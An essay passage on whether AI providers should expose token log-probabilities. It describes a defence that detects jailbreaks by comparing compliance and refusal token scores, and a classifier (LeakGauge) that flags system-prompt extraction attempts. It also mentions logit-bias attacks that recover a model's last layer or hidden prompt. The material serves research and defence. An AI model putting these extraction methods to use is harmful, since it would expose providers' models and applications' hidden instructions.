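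Park and colleagues studied how jailbreaks succeed by comparing, at each token of a reply, the model's scores for words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", with its scores for words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". In tests on four open models, they stopped a reply if refusal words hadn't scored higher than compliance words within five tokens. This cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. It didn't block any plain harmless requests, but it blocked 46% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack.

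They then hid all but the 20 highest scores. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens remained in the list, and the resulting measure barely correlated with the original. Keeping 200 scores wasn't enough either. So the APIs that return 20 logprobs never supported this research by themselves. Before March 2024, a researcher could have used logit bias to bring the missing tokens into OpenAI's list. At four tokens per query, covering about 100 tokens would have taken 25 queries for each position in the reply.

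Token probabilities can also help protect an application's hidden instructions. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LeakGauge, which adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" after a user's message. Before the model answers, a small classifier uses the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, because these probabilities differ between ordinary questions and attempts to extract the prompt. On types of attack it hadn't seen in training, the classifier scored between 0.944 and 0.996 across 11 open models, where 0.5 is guessing. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter model, the check added about ten milliseconds per request.

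Like likelihood-based benchmarks, LeakGauge needs the model's scores for text supplied to it. A company that builds its product on a closed API therefore can't add LeakGauge, although the API's provider could. The provider could also give the company these scores without exposing them to the product's users, because the API's response goes to the company's server.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had the same difficulty when auditing what influences an agent's choice of action. Its full method scores the tokens of a chosen action. For closed models, it had to ask the model whether the context supported the action and compare the logprobs of "yes" and "no". Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable scores, and these allowed only a rough approximation of the full audit.

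### Open features or vetted access

Many of these users need far less than the 2024 attackers did. Logprob tracking uses one fixed prompt and no logit bias, and a confidence estimate often needs only the score of a single label. An API can return a few logprobs without making the last-layer attack possible again, as long as logit bias doesn't affect them. They would add little for a distiller who already has the model's worked solutions. In Nie and colleagues' small experiment, those solutions improved student models far more than top-k scores did. A short list can still reveal details such as the number format, but adding a little noise prevents that. Providers have good reason to offer a few logprobs to every customer.

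There is a weaker case for offering full distributions, scores for supplied text, and logit bias that changes the returned scores. Researchers can use all of them, but so can people trying to recover a model's last layer or a hidden prompt. A provider could offer these features to approved researchers, with query limits. Providers have given researchers special permission before. OpenAI authorized Carlini and colleagues' attacks on its models, and Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some of its retired models.

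The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for the models that pose the most serious risks. It asks companies that sign its safety chapter to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. That could help people who study dangerous capabilities, but a linguist comparing two sentences or a small company checking whether its supplier has changed a model probably wouldn't qualify as an evaluator.

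Vetting also tends to favour people with a recognized employer. Song, who developed FlashProve-Next, is an independent researcher and might fail a check that requires a university or company address. Students and researchers at little-known institutions could have the same problem, even when their work carries little risk.

Identity checks don't reliably keep attackers out either, as the fraudulent accounts in the campaigns against Claude showed. Anthropic's tighter checks on educational and start-up accounts also subject honest applicants to more scrutiny. An approved user can pass on data or have an account stolen, so a vetted tier would still need query limits and monitoring.

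Vetting does not work for audits of the provider, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor can give that account the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could do something similar by recognizing their test prompts. An auditor needs to look like any other customer, which is possible only if ordinary accounts receive the scores the audit uses.
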